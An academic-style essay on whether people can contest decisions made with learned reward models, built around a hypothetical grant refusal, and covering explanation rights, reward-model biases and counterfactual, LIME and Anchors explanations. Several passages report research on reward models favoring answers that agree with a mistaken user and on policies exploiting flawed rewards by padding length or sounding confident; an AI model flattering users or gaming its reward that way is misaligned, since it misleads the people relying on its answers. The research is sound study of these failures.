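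Ms R. could refute the agency's stated reason by proving that she was employed throughout her leave and that the fund therefore covers her. If the agency did refuse her for that reason, the refusal no longer has a basis. But if it refused her for a different reason, it can keep offering new justifications while the score stays at 1.1. A justification supports a real appeal only if the agency commits to withdrawing the refusal when the justification fails.

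A sound justification can also conceal an unlawful reason. An employer might reject a candidate because of his race and truthfully say that he lacked experience. Huang and Grote argue that the candidate has grounds to contest the decision if he would have been accepted had he been of another race, even if race was not the main reason. Legal requirements are often similar. EU law requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and US lenders must name factors they actually scored.

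### Human officials and the double standard

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that people often need the reasons behind a decision but doubts that a machine has any. She imagines a lender that refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The applicant could reasonably ask why that matters. A long history may indicate responsible borrowing, or it may merely go along with being affluent, which would be a less fair basis for lending. Taylor thinks asking an automated system for such reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on you.

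An institution may have its own reasons for using a system, but Taylor points out that these are often hidden too. With a reward model, the caseworkers who made the comparisons are another possible source of reasons. But they may not have agreed with each other, and training combined their choices into a single scoring function. Perhaps none of them would recognise the basis for Ms R.'s score.

Taylor also objects that a right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. She would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes, though she admits it is unclear how well this would serve all the purposes of an explanation. Good outcomes overall would not show that Ms R.'s refusal was right.

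Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they argue that such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right. It is hard to know how rare they are, however, because such errors tend to go unnoticed when nobody gives an explanation. Their argument also leaves room for a narrower duty to explain a decision once somebody produces evidence that it may be wrong.

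The comparison with people is central to the work of Zerilli and colleagues, whom Huang and Grote cite on the risk of a double standard. Human officials can usually give reasons for a decision, but they often don't know what led them to it. An official may decide on a hunch and find a respectable reason afterwards. Nobody expects her to explain her brain activity, so it seems inconsistent to reject a useful algorithm because its internal workings are hard to interpret.

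Vredenburgh's argument largely avoids this objection because it applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as to algorithms. She cites a pilot programme in Indiana that automated decisions about welfare eligibility. People received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and could no longer call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, so they lost an explanation that a human official used to give them.

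An official's reason is useful to an applicant even if the official made it up after deciding. The applicant can dispute it, show that it doesn't fit the facts, or point out that the official ignored it in another case, and the official may change her mind. Ms R. cannot argue with a score in this way.

Another reply concerns power, since a single model can apply the same mistake to every applicant, while one official's bad habits affect only the people she deals with. Lazar (2022) argues that computational systems strengthen existing power relations and create new ones, so members of the community must be able to tell whether those in power are using these systems legitimately. On his view, the agency owes an explanation to the public as well as to Ms R., and a plausible defence of her refusal would not be enough.

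The double-standard objection is persuasive against demanding a complete account of a model's workings, since no official could give such an account of her own thinking. It is a much weaker defence of giving no reason at all. It also raises a problem for the obvious remedy of having caseworkers write down their reasons as they compare files. If people often misjudge why they chose something, the written reasons may not match what influenced their choices, and the model learns from the choices.

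### A score with no recorded reason

If an appeal requires the operative reason, Ms R.'s agency cannot provide it from its records. It would have to work out from the model what lowered her score and show that this explanation was faithful, meaning that it named what actually drove the output. If it could not, it would have a strong reason to stop using the model for these decisions. Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion about high-stakes systems that distribute entitlements. She would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand the rules they have to meet.

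If a sound justification is enough, the agency can keep the model, but it needs a policy that can justify its decisions. Somebody has to decide whether the fund covers people who have just returned from parental leave. The caseworkers' comparisons cannot settle this, because the files they compared did not record leave. Having a language model write the justification would not help either, because it could probably write an equally convincing one for giving Ms R. the grant.

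If there were a clear policy, Ms R. could argue that it covers her, and a reviewer could decide her case afresh. That would correct one decision but leave the model unchanged.

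## How a learned reward scores a case

The model learned to score files from caseworkers' choices between pairs of them, and it gave Ms R.'s file 1.1. She was refused because that score is below the 1.5 cut-off. Nobody has to state a reason at any step.

### From choices to a score

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a score, and that people choose the higher-scoring of two items more often when the scores are further apart. For two files A and B,

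P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If two files have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of two points raises the chance to about 88%.

A new network's scores are close to random. Training improves them with a loss, which is a penalty for each recorded choice:

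loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is small if the network gave the chosen file a much higher score, and large if it gave the rejected file the higher score. The training program adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all the choices. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) represents each training example for a chatbot's reward model as a question, two answers, and a 0 or 1 showing which answer the person preferred. Each of the agency's examples would be two files and a 0 or 1 showing which file was chosen.

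Ms R.'s score is 0.4 below the cut-off, and σ(−0.4) is about 0.40. The model therefore predicts that a caseworker would choose her file over one exactly at the cut-off about four times in ten. She is refused because her score is below the cut-off, even though the predicted choice is close to even.

### What a score of 1.1 means

If the agency added 5 to every score, Ms R. would have 6.1 and the borderline file 6.5. The difference would still be −0.4, so every probability and every loss would stay the same. The agency therefore cannot use the caseworkers' choices to decide between the two scales, and Ms R.'s original score of 1.1 has meaning only in comparison with another score.

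In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note that the comparisons used in chatbot training determine a reward only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. An agency would face a similar problem if caseworkers only compared files from the same office. Their choices would rank the applicants within each office but would not determine how one office's scores compare with another's. The same cut-off of 1.5 could then be stricter in one office than in another.

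The comparisons do not determine the cut-off either. A caseworker who chooses one file over another may think that both applicants deserve a grant, or that neither does, so the training data contain no judgement that Ms R., or anyone like her, should be refused. The agency has to set the cut-off of 1.5 in some other way, perhaps by working out how many grants its budget will cover. The cut-off may be the only part of the decision that somebody at the agency can give a reason for.

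How one file scores relative to another can also depend heavily on comparisons with a third. Suppose A beats K 99% of the time, and K beats B only 2% of the time. The formula then implies that A beats B about 67% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that such inferences are fragile when preferences are nearly unanimous. If the model learned 99.99% instead of 99% for the first pair, the implied chance that A beats B would rise to 99.5%. If it learned 98.01%, the chance would fall to about 50%. A few dozen comparisons of A and K could not reliably distinguish 98.01% from 99.99%.

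### Where the reasons drop out

One caseworker may pass over a file like Ms R.'s because she takes the gap as a sign of unwillingness to work, and a second may do so because the other applicant has three children, but the training data records both choices as the same digit.

Courts keep more than this. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges, since both extend patterns from past decisions to new cases. But a judge also gives reasons, which inform later decisions. A lawyer can then argue that an earlier ruling depended on a fact absent from her client's case. If the court had published only who won, she could guess at the rule but could not show that it did not apply to her client.

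More information is lost when the agency pools the caseworkers' choices. The model produces the same 40%, and so the same score, whether every caseworker has a 40% chance of choosing Ms R. over the borderline applicant or 40% of caseworkers would always choose her and the rest never would. In the first case, every caseworker finds the files hard to separate. In the second, the caseworkers disagree about something, possibly whether gaps in employment should count at all, and a reviewer ought to settle it.

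Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the model does not receive as input, such as the identity of the person choosing or the standard she applies. They proved that a model trained in the usual way on data with hidden context ranks items by Borda count, a voting rule that orders items by their average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each item any score.

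Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 55% of caseworkers rank Ms R. first, Mr S. second and Ms T. third, while the other 45% rank Mr S. first, Ms T. second and Ms R. third. Most caseworkers would choose Ms R. over Mr S., but the model would give Mr S. the higher score. Her average chance of beating the other two is 55%, while his is 72.5%, because he beats her 45% of the time and always beats Ms T. Borda count is a respectable voting rule and the result is defensible, but the agency would have adopted the rule without choosing it, and Ms R. would be unlikely to learn that there was a rule to object to.

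Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on paying for college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. A method with data on how much each user gained or lost could take this difference into account. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit.

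Their own method estimates a range of scores for each item instead of a single one. They tested it on chatbot comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the items' visible features explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. This drop revealed that people had used different standards, even though the method was given no information about them.

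A model of this kind could show the agency that caseworkers were divided over Ms R.'s file, but not why. That division would be a good reason to have a person review the file. Careless use of the model could also do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that ranking answers by the low end of their score range made a reward model less likely to favour harmful ones. Ranking applicants the same way would push down everyone about whom caseworkers disagreed.

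### Different rewards, same choices

A model may predict every choice correctly but on the wrong basis. Suppose that long employment gaps and low savings always appeared together in past files. One model subtracts 0.4 for the gap, and another subtracts 0.4 for the savings. Their scores match on every past file, and both score Ms R. at 1.1. If the agency replaced the gap in her file with continuous employment, the first model would score her at 1.5 and she would get the grant, while the second would still score her at 1.1. More files of the same kind would never show which model was right. This is one reason models retrained on the same choices can score the same person differently.

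*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much ambiguity about the reward different kinds of data leave. Unlimited comparisons reveal how far apart the scores of the compared items are if people's choices contain exactly the random error that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, but little more than the order of the scores if people never err. Real choices probably fit neither description exactly, and real data are limited.

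Skalse and colleagues add that ambiguity does no harm when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome. The agency could use this in its defence, because a model that subtracts points for gaps and one that subtracts them for savings rank applicants identically as long as new files resemble the old ones. In her appeal, however, Ms R. is asking what would have happened if her file had been different, and there the two versions give different results.

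### What reward models respond to

Researchers have measured what chatbot reward models respond to by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the score changes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the top model in a standard ranking at the time.

One test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words. A model that scored only correctness would choose the short and padded correct answers over the wrong one equally often, but none of the five reward models tested did. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised padding and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

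Other irrelevant changes affected the results. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The position of the correct answer in a list shifted the results by 2 to 28%, depending on the model. Fein and colleagues also took questions that a model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

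Style can outweigh content in a reward model's scores. RM-Bench, a set of tests for reward models, includes hard cases in which the better answer has plainer formatting or less detail than the worse one. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model trained in the ordinary way picked the better answer in only 42% of these cases, which is worse than chance. It did so in 87.6% of the easy cases, where the better answer also had more formatting or detail. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses another benchmark that covers seven superficial qualities, including an assertive tone and appeals to authority.

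Dialect is more worrying for an institution that reads what applicants write. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, translated 1,843 test items into African American Language using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 reward models were less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred on the translated items. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. The models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals.

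That second result did not hold up as well on text written by people. On Mire and colleagues' 2,365 pairs of human-written texts with the same meaning in both dialects, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found similarly mixed results when testing ten reward models on reasoning problems, each written in both dialects and paired with the same correct answer. Eight models gave different scores depending on the dialect, but the differences were small and their direction changed with the topic. On average, scores were higher for the standard English version of problems about algorithms and for the African American version of problems about planning.

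An inconsistent bias may be harder for someone bringing an appeal to prove than a steady one. A regulator could show a steady bias against a dialect with a single average. But if the model marks the dialect down on some topics and up on others, the average may look fair even though individual applicants lose points for how they write.

These studies tested chatbot answers, not files about people, so their figures do not apply to a grant agency. But they show that a model can learn to reward things that the people who trained it would not defend. If Ms R.'s form had a box for a personal statement, and she wrote that she wasn't entirely sure of her dates of employment, that admission might have lowered her score.

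### When the reward trains a policy

The agency could instead use the reward model to train a policy that makes the decisions. Such training usually rewards high scores while penalising the policy for moving too far from the model it started as. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the policy change a lot.

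Suppose caseworkers had compared letters granting and refusing applications like Ms R.'s, and 60% had chosen the refusal. The reward for a refusal would then be about 0.4 higher than the reward for a grant. If the original model was equally likely to write either letter, and β is 1, the trained policy refuses about 60% of the time, just as the caseworkers did. If β is 0.1, it refuses about 98% of the time, which almost completely hides the caseworkers' disagreement.

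If the agency kept the reward model, it could use the model to score the policy's refusal letter, but the score would rate the letter and not Ms R. Somebody would have to test the policy itself to find out whether the gap counted against her.

A policy can pick up the flaws of its reward in ways that are hard to trace from its answers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on legal questions with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because its answers grew until they hit the length limit, which cut off the final line where the "yes" or "no" belonged. The share of answers with a usable verdict fell from 90% to 10.9%. Sahoo and Shenk could trace the cause because they had written the reward themselves and could see that it rewarded length, which they would first have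 had to discover if the reward had been learned.

### Correcting the model after an appeal

If Ms R. wins, the agency can pay her the grant without changing any model, but correcting how it treats the next parent who returns from leave is much harder.

The obvious step is to record that Ms R.'s file should have beaten the borderline one and retrain the model. The simplest kind of model stores a separate score for each file. If caseworkers had compared the two files 100 times and hers had won 40, one more win would raise its score by about 0.02. It would need 20 extra wins in total to draw level.

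A neural network computes every applicant's score from the same weights, so one new comparison could change Ms R.'s score by more or less than 0.02, and it will change other applicants' scores too. The network might raise her score by giving the gap less weight, or by giving more weight to something else in her file, such as her postcode. Like the original choices, the correction shows who should have won but not why.

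Individual choices can still matter when a score is near a boundary. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examined chatbot rankings calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula. Removing a few votes sometimes changed which chatbots came top, and pairs with close scores were the most likely to switch places. Similarly, removing a few choices could move an applicant from just below a cut-off to above it.

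The agency could also look for past choices that lowered Ms R.'s score. Min and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. They made this practical for large reward models by compressing the data stored for each example from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. When they applied the method to a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged choices to be wrong. If the agency had kept the caseworkers' names, it could ask them why they made the most influential choices. Their answers might reveal a mistake, although people do not always remember or know their reasons.

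A more direct way to change how the model treats leave is to write comparisons for that purpose. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for chatbots in *RewardExplainer*. They add a superficially attractive feature to the worse of two answers, leave the better one unchanged, and train the reward model to keep choosing the better one. Ms R.'s agency could pair strong applications from parents on leave with weaker ones from people who had never stopped working. It could also include pairs of files that were identical except for the leave, and record each pair twice, with each file preferred once, so that the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Both methods require a form that records leave. On the present form, a correction meant for parents would apply to anyone with a six-month gap.

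Such corrections can have side effects. The method in *Patterning in Practice* raised accuracy on the hard cases from 42% to 54.3%, but lowered it on the easy ones from 87.6% to 74%. Fein and colleagues did better with a method that removes a single direction from the network's internal activity. It reduced the biases about length, hedging and position, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 69.3% or more, compared with 70.1% before. The method did not work for agreement with a mistaken user, because the models used much the same internal signal for helpful and harmful agreement. No one can know in advance whether a bias about parental leave would be easy or hard to remove.

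Changing the reward model does not change a policy that the agency has already trained, because the policy has its own weights. The agency would have to retrain it with the corrected reward and then check what the policy had learned.

Lamparth and colleagues show why the check is necessary. They trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty apparently pushed the model to earn reward by sounding confident instead of by writing longer answers.

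They also proved that no test of a reward model on a fixed set of examples can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that only shifts the bias to another feature. A tester has to compare policies trained on the reward model before and after the correction, and measure other features as well as the one she meant to fix. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift. An agency that tested only the reward model on old files could mistakenly announce that it had fixed its treatment of parents. The risk is smaller if the agency uses the reward model to score files directly, because applicants, unlike a policy, are not trained over thousands of rounds to raise their scores.

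### The case for learned rewards

The best argument for using a learned reward is that people often know more than they can write down. Skalse and colleagues point out that reward learning has worked on tasks for which nobody could feasibly write a reward by hand. An experienced caseworker might notice that a mix of irregular pay, a recent move and small unpaid bills often comes before an eviction. A committee drawing up a points table might never think of that combination, but a network trained on enough of the caseworker's choices could learn it. Some applicants would then get help that a written rule would have denied them.

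Developers can also test how well a model has learned by holding back some of the choices and counting how often the model gives the preferred item the higher score. The 17 models that Mire and colleagues studied gave the preferred answer the higher score in 70% to 89% of the original test items. The same kind of testing revealed the biases described above. A human decision maker's biases may be just as large and much harder to measure, because nobody can have a tribunal rule on 1,843 altered cases to see whether dialect affects its rulings.

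This is a strong argument for preferring a tested model to an untested official, but it helps Ms R less. Accuracy here means agreement with the caseworkers, so if most of them marked down anyone with a gap, a model that did the same would count as accurate. She also cannot answer a consideration that nobody could put into words. If the model lowered her score because of a subtle pattern in her file, that pattern might be a good sign that she did not need the grant, or it might be another result of her leave.

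Testing could still help Ms R. if the agency checked the model on parents who, like her, had recently been on leave. It could add leave to its form, ask caseworkers to compare a few hundred new files, and measure the model's accuracy separately for those parents. If the model agreed with caseworkers on 85% of other applicants but only 60% of those parents, Ms R. would have good evidence that it might have been wrong about her. That should be enough to get her refusal reviewed, even if nobody yet knew why the model did worse on those parents.

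## Explanations and other evidence that a decision was wrong

The caseworkers left no reasons for Ms R.'s score of 1.1, but the agency can still try to work out what lowered it. It can use a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output computed afterwards, from outside the process that produced it. This is usually done by changing details in the file and seeing how the score changes, which works on almost any model. Developers have also built explainers specifically for reward models.

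Ms R. may learn from such an explanation what affected her score, but it is much less likely to show that the refusal was wrong. Some evidence that can show this does not explain the model at all.

### Three ways to explain an output

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the input that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have got the grant if you had had no gap in employment". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, compute one by searching for an altered file x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

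λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, y′ is the score the person needed, and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one, x. The program gradually raises λ, the weight on reaching the target, until the altered file scores close enough to y′. For Ms R., y′ would be 1.5.

Many altered files would reach the target, and the distance d determines which one the person hears about. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and adding up the results, which tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. They showed how much the distance matters by applying different distances to the same student and the same small network, which predicted law students' first-year grades. The student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With a distance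 that ignored the different ranges of the two features, she needed a grade average of 8.4 to reach an average prediction, far outside the range of real grades. With a distance that allowed for the ranges, she needed an exam score of 34.1 and almost the same grade average she already had.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, estimates how much each feature raised or lowered the output. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, it makes many altered versions of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of a few features to the results, giving more influence to the versions closest to the original, and the feature weights in that sum are the explanation. For Ms R., LIME might give a large negative weight to the gap and a small one to her savings.

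LIME is good at exposing faulty models. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the program relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". But a LIME explanation can mislead if the score changes direction sharply near the person's case, because a weighted sum can't capture those changes. The explanation also depends on how wide a neighbourhood LIME samples around the case. Wachter and colleagues drew a curve on which the score appears to rise with a feature at one width and fall with it at another. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the sampling itself makes a LIME explanation uncertain.

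Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weights with an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same output, say for at least 95% of altered cases that meet them. The program starts with an empty rule and tries adding each feature of the case. It keeps the one that makes the output most stable on sampled cases, and repeats this until it is confident of reaching 95%. For one model of online loans, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For scores between 649 and 699, the rule also needed the size of the loan. Cases near a boundary may need longer rules, and Ms R.'s could be one of them.

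### The claim that counterfactuals help people contest

Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals could help people understand decisions, contest them and get better ones in future. In 2017, eight years before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, they read the GDPR as letting a person correct her data but not requiring the institution to tell her which data had mattered. Someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of entries. If she learned from a counterfactual that a higher income would have got her the loan, she could go straight to the income entry and check it, without needing to know why the model used income.

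They also recommended giving people several counterfactuals, and either computing them at the time of the decision or keeping a copy of the model that made it. Otherwise, an agency that has retrained its model since refusing Ms R. can only explain what the new model would do.

They stated the limits of their claim. If changing a person's race changes the outcome, the outcome depended on race. But a counterfactual that changes something else does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the things the decision depended on.

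So a counterfactual can help someone find a false entry in her file. If every entry is true, it is less clear how she can use the counterfactual.

### What makes a decision correct

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it matches the fact the decision maker is trying to determine. In lending, that means approving applicants who will repay and rejecting those who won't. "Normative" here refers only to the institution's own aims, which could be bad.

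A second standard, epistemic correctness, accounts for the fact that lenders can't know in advance who will repay. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x will repay, and let τ be the lender's chosen threshold. A decision is epistemically correct if it approves the person exactly when p(x) is above τ. If a lender approves a borrower whose 95% chance of repaying is above τ, and she then loses her job and defaults, the approval was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

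In practice the lender has only the model's estimate of p and its own record of x. Either can be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest:

| Level | What the person can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the fact the institution wants to know | Relevant facts the model did not consider |
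| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what her true features warrant | Wrong inputs, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | Counterfactuals or Anchors that conflict with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar case | LIME weights that conflict with a sound intuition |

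The lower two levels are weak because nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere near any given person.

### Why explanations reveal only a nearby error

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas have suggested that people can contest a decision when its explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a conflict in a public set of German credit data. A decision tree rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger request to hurt an application, so the tree had probably made a mistake, but the mistake could be either the rejection at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382. The tree was also slightly less accurate than approving everybody would have been. It was right 68% of the time, while 70% of the applicants in the data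 were good risks.

Theorem 1 covers counterfactuals. Suppose two very similar people should get the same decision, but the model approves one and refuses the other. One decision must be wrong, but it could be the approval.

Freiesleben and colleagues give a counterexample in which it isn't. A lender knows one number about each applicant, x, which equals her true chance of repaying. It wants to approve anyone whose chance is above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong. It estimates the chance as 2x for applicants below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the rest, so it approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75.

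An applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused a loan. Her counterfactual is an applicant at 0.26, who gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. (The original example uses 0.25, which falls exactly on the threshold.) The two applicants are nearly the same and should get the same decision, so the refused applicant is right that the model has made a mistake. But the lender was right to refuse her, because she was unlikely to repay, and the mistake was approving the applicant at 0.26.

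Theorem 2 covers LIME. Suppose the true chance of repaying never falls as some feature rises, but LIME gives that feature a negative weight. If LIME's weighted sum fits the model with an average squared error smaller than the variance of that feature's term in the sum, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere nearby. The decisions may still all be right. In the lender's case, the model's estimate falls as x rises above 0.5, although the true chance goes up. LIME would correctly report the falling estimate for an applicant at 0.60, but the model still correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

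Theorem 3 covers Anchors. Suppose that under a correct rule, anyone who meets certain conditions should be approved, while an anchor shows that the model refuses 95% of nearby cases that meet certain other conditions. If more than 5% of all the sampled cases meet both sets of conditions, the model must wrongly refuse at least one of them, though not necessarily the applicant's. If the correct rule covered her case, she could use it to show that her refusal was wrong and would not need the anchor.

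If Ms R. only wants a review, Theorem 1 may be more useful than this, but only if she has a separate reason to think that she and her imaginary neighbour deserve the same decision. The theorem would then narrow the error down to their two decisions, which sounds like the serious possibility of error that Huang and Grote require. The similarity of their files isn't enough, because any cut-off separates people who are almost the same. With a cut-off of 1.5, the agency would refuse someone at 1.49 and pay someone at 1.51 even if its model were perfect.

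### Choosing which changes to test

Counterfactuals are more useful when the complaint is that a decision used something it should not have. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change might report only the first. They argue that Kenji can still rely on the second, because there is no neutral measure of which change is smaller. The three theorems do not count against this use, because Kenji objects to the role of race, and his objection holds even if the employer predicted his performance correctly.

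Testing one forbidden feature at a time can miss discrimination. A non-white woman might still be rejected if she were a white woman or a non-white man, but accepted if she were a white man. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, from 31 with five yes-or-no features to 1,023 with ten.

For other errors, counterfactuals often help less. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to cause excess iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your predicted risk would not be high" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't fit him. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would reveal this only if it happened to mention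 that ratio. The bank could more easily show her the file and ask whether it was right.

The institution also has some choice in what it tells people. Ms R.'s agency might truthfully write that she would have got the grant if her savings had been lower, and never mention the gap. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking. It is hard to detect because each statement can be true.

Huang and Grote propose that the person should choose the changes and run them on the model herself, a limited number of times. Unlimited queries might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. A caseworker with legal and statistical training would help her choose. Kyle Behm, for instance, knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised it was relevant to a personality test. This arrangement would cost money and might help well-off applicants game the system.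 Huang and Grote offer it as one practical option, and warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap remedy that works on its own.

Ms R. could use three queries to test whether only removing the gap brought her score to 1.5. The first would remove the gap, the second would restore it and lower her savings, and the third would change her postcode. No query could test the effect of her leave, because the form does not record it.

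### Wrong records and missing facts

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong inputs, overruling evidence and predictive multiplicity.

Wrong inputs are the simplest ground for an appeal. A person proves that an entry in her file is false, and the institution runs the model again with the true value. By Theorem 5, the original decision was wrong if the new output differs from the old one and the model decides correctly whenever its inputs are true. The assumption about the model is strong, but an institution could hardly reject it without casting doubt on all its other decisions. To use this ground, people need to see their data and test corrected values.

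Whether Ms R. has this ground depends on what the form means by a gap. If it means months without an employer, the entry is false because she had a job throughout, and the agency should set the gap to zero and run the model again. If it means months away from work, the entry is true, and her leave is a further fact that the form left out.

In that case her leave is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, provided that it would change which decision is right. Such evidence concerns something the model never considered. They give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the professor first knew, but a reasonable professor would now withdraw it.

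Theorem 6 supports this with a general result. A decision maker who uses the best possible model of the original features plus the new evidence makes, on average, no more mistakes than one who uses the best possible model of the original features alone.

As stated, the theorem requires a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a bank approves only people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. It approves everyone in a group with an 81% chance and is wrong about 19% of them. A new fact then splits the group into equal halves with chances of 79% and 83%. The bank now refuses the first half, although 79% of them would have repaid, and its error rate for the whole group rises to 48%. Weighting errors by their cost repairs the result. A bank with an 80% threshold is in effect treating a bad loan as four times as costly as a wrong refusal, and with that weighting the new fact slightly reduces the total cost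 of its errors.

The theorem also compares two ideal models, but the agency has no model that takes leave into account. So Ms R. has to explain why her leave should change the result, and a person has to judge whether it should. Freiesleben and colleagues think an institution should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about the person being assessed.

### When equally good models disagree

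One way to measure that uncertainty is to retrain the model while varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. Models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity.

Suppose the agency trains ten new models in the same way and on the same choices as the old one, and they are all about equally accurate. Four would give Ms R. the grant and six would refuse it. At least four of the models must be wrong about her, because six are wrong if she should get the grant and four are wrong if she should not.

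Theorem 4 states this in general form. For a model drawn at random from the training process,

P(wrong about this person) ≥ min(P(approve), P(refuse)).

The agency can estimate the right-hand side from its trained models by taking the smaller of the two shares. For Ms R., the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, so the estimate is 0.4.

This figure is a lower bound on how often models trained in this way get her case wrong, not the chance that her own refusal was wrong. Whether her refusal was an error depends on whether she should have had the grant, and she can't learn that from the models. The agency could even point out that most of them refused her. But she can show that a different random seed might well have got her the grant, which seems enough for a review but not for a reversal.

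Ten models are also too few for a precise estimate. With four approvals out of ten, the true share of models that would approve her could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%. The estimator is too low on average. If the models were evenly divided, samples of ten would give an average estimate of about 0.38 instead of 0.5.

Disagreement can arise because all ten scores are close to the cut-off, which would make Ms R. a borderline case. It can also arise because the scores are far apart, which would suggest that the caseworkers' choices contain little information about files like hers. More comparisons of such files could help if the scores are far apart, but would probably do little if they are all close to the cut-off.

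The result depends on which models the agency trains and reports. The agency could vary only one minor setting, or train fifty models and report only the ten that agreed. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want a random sample from all the plausible, accurate models, drawn without regard to the person's file. They admit their account works best when the institution wants to find its own mistakes, and they leave open who should produce the evidence when it doesn't.

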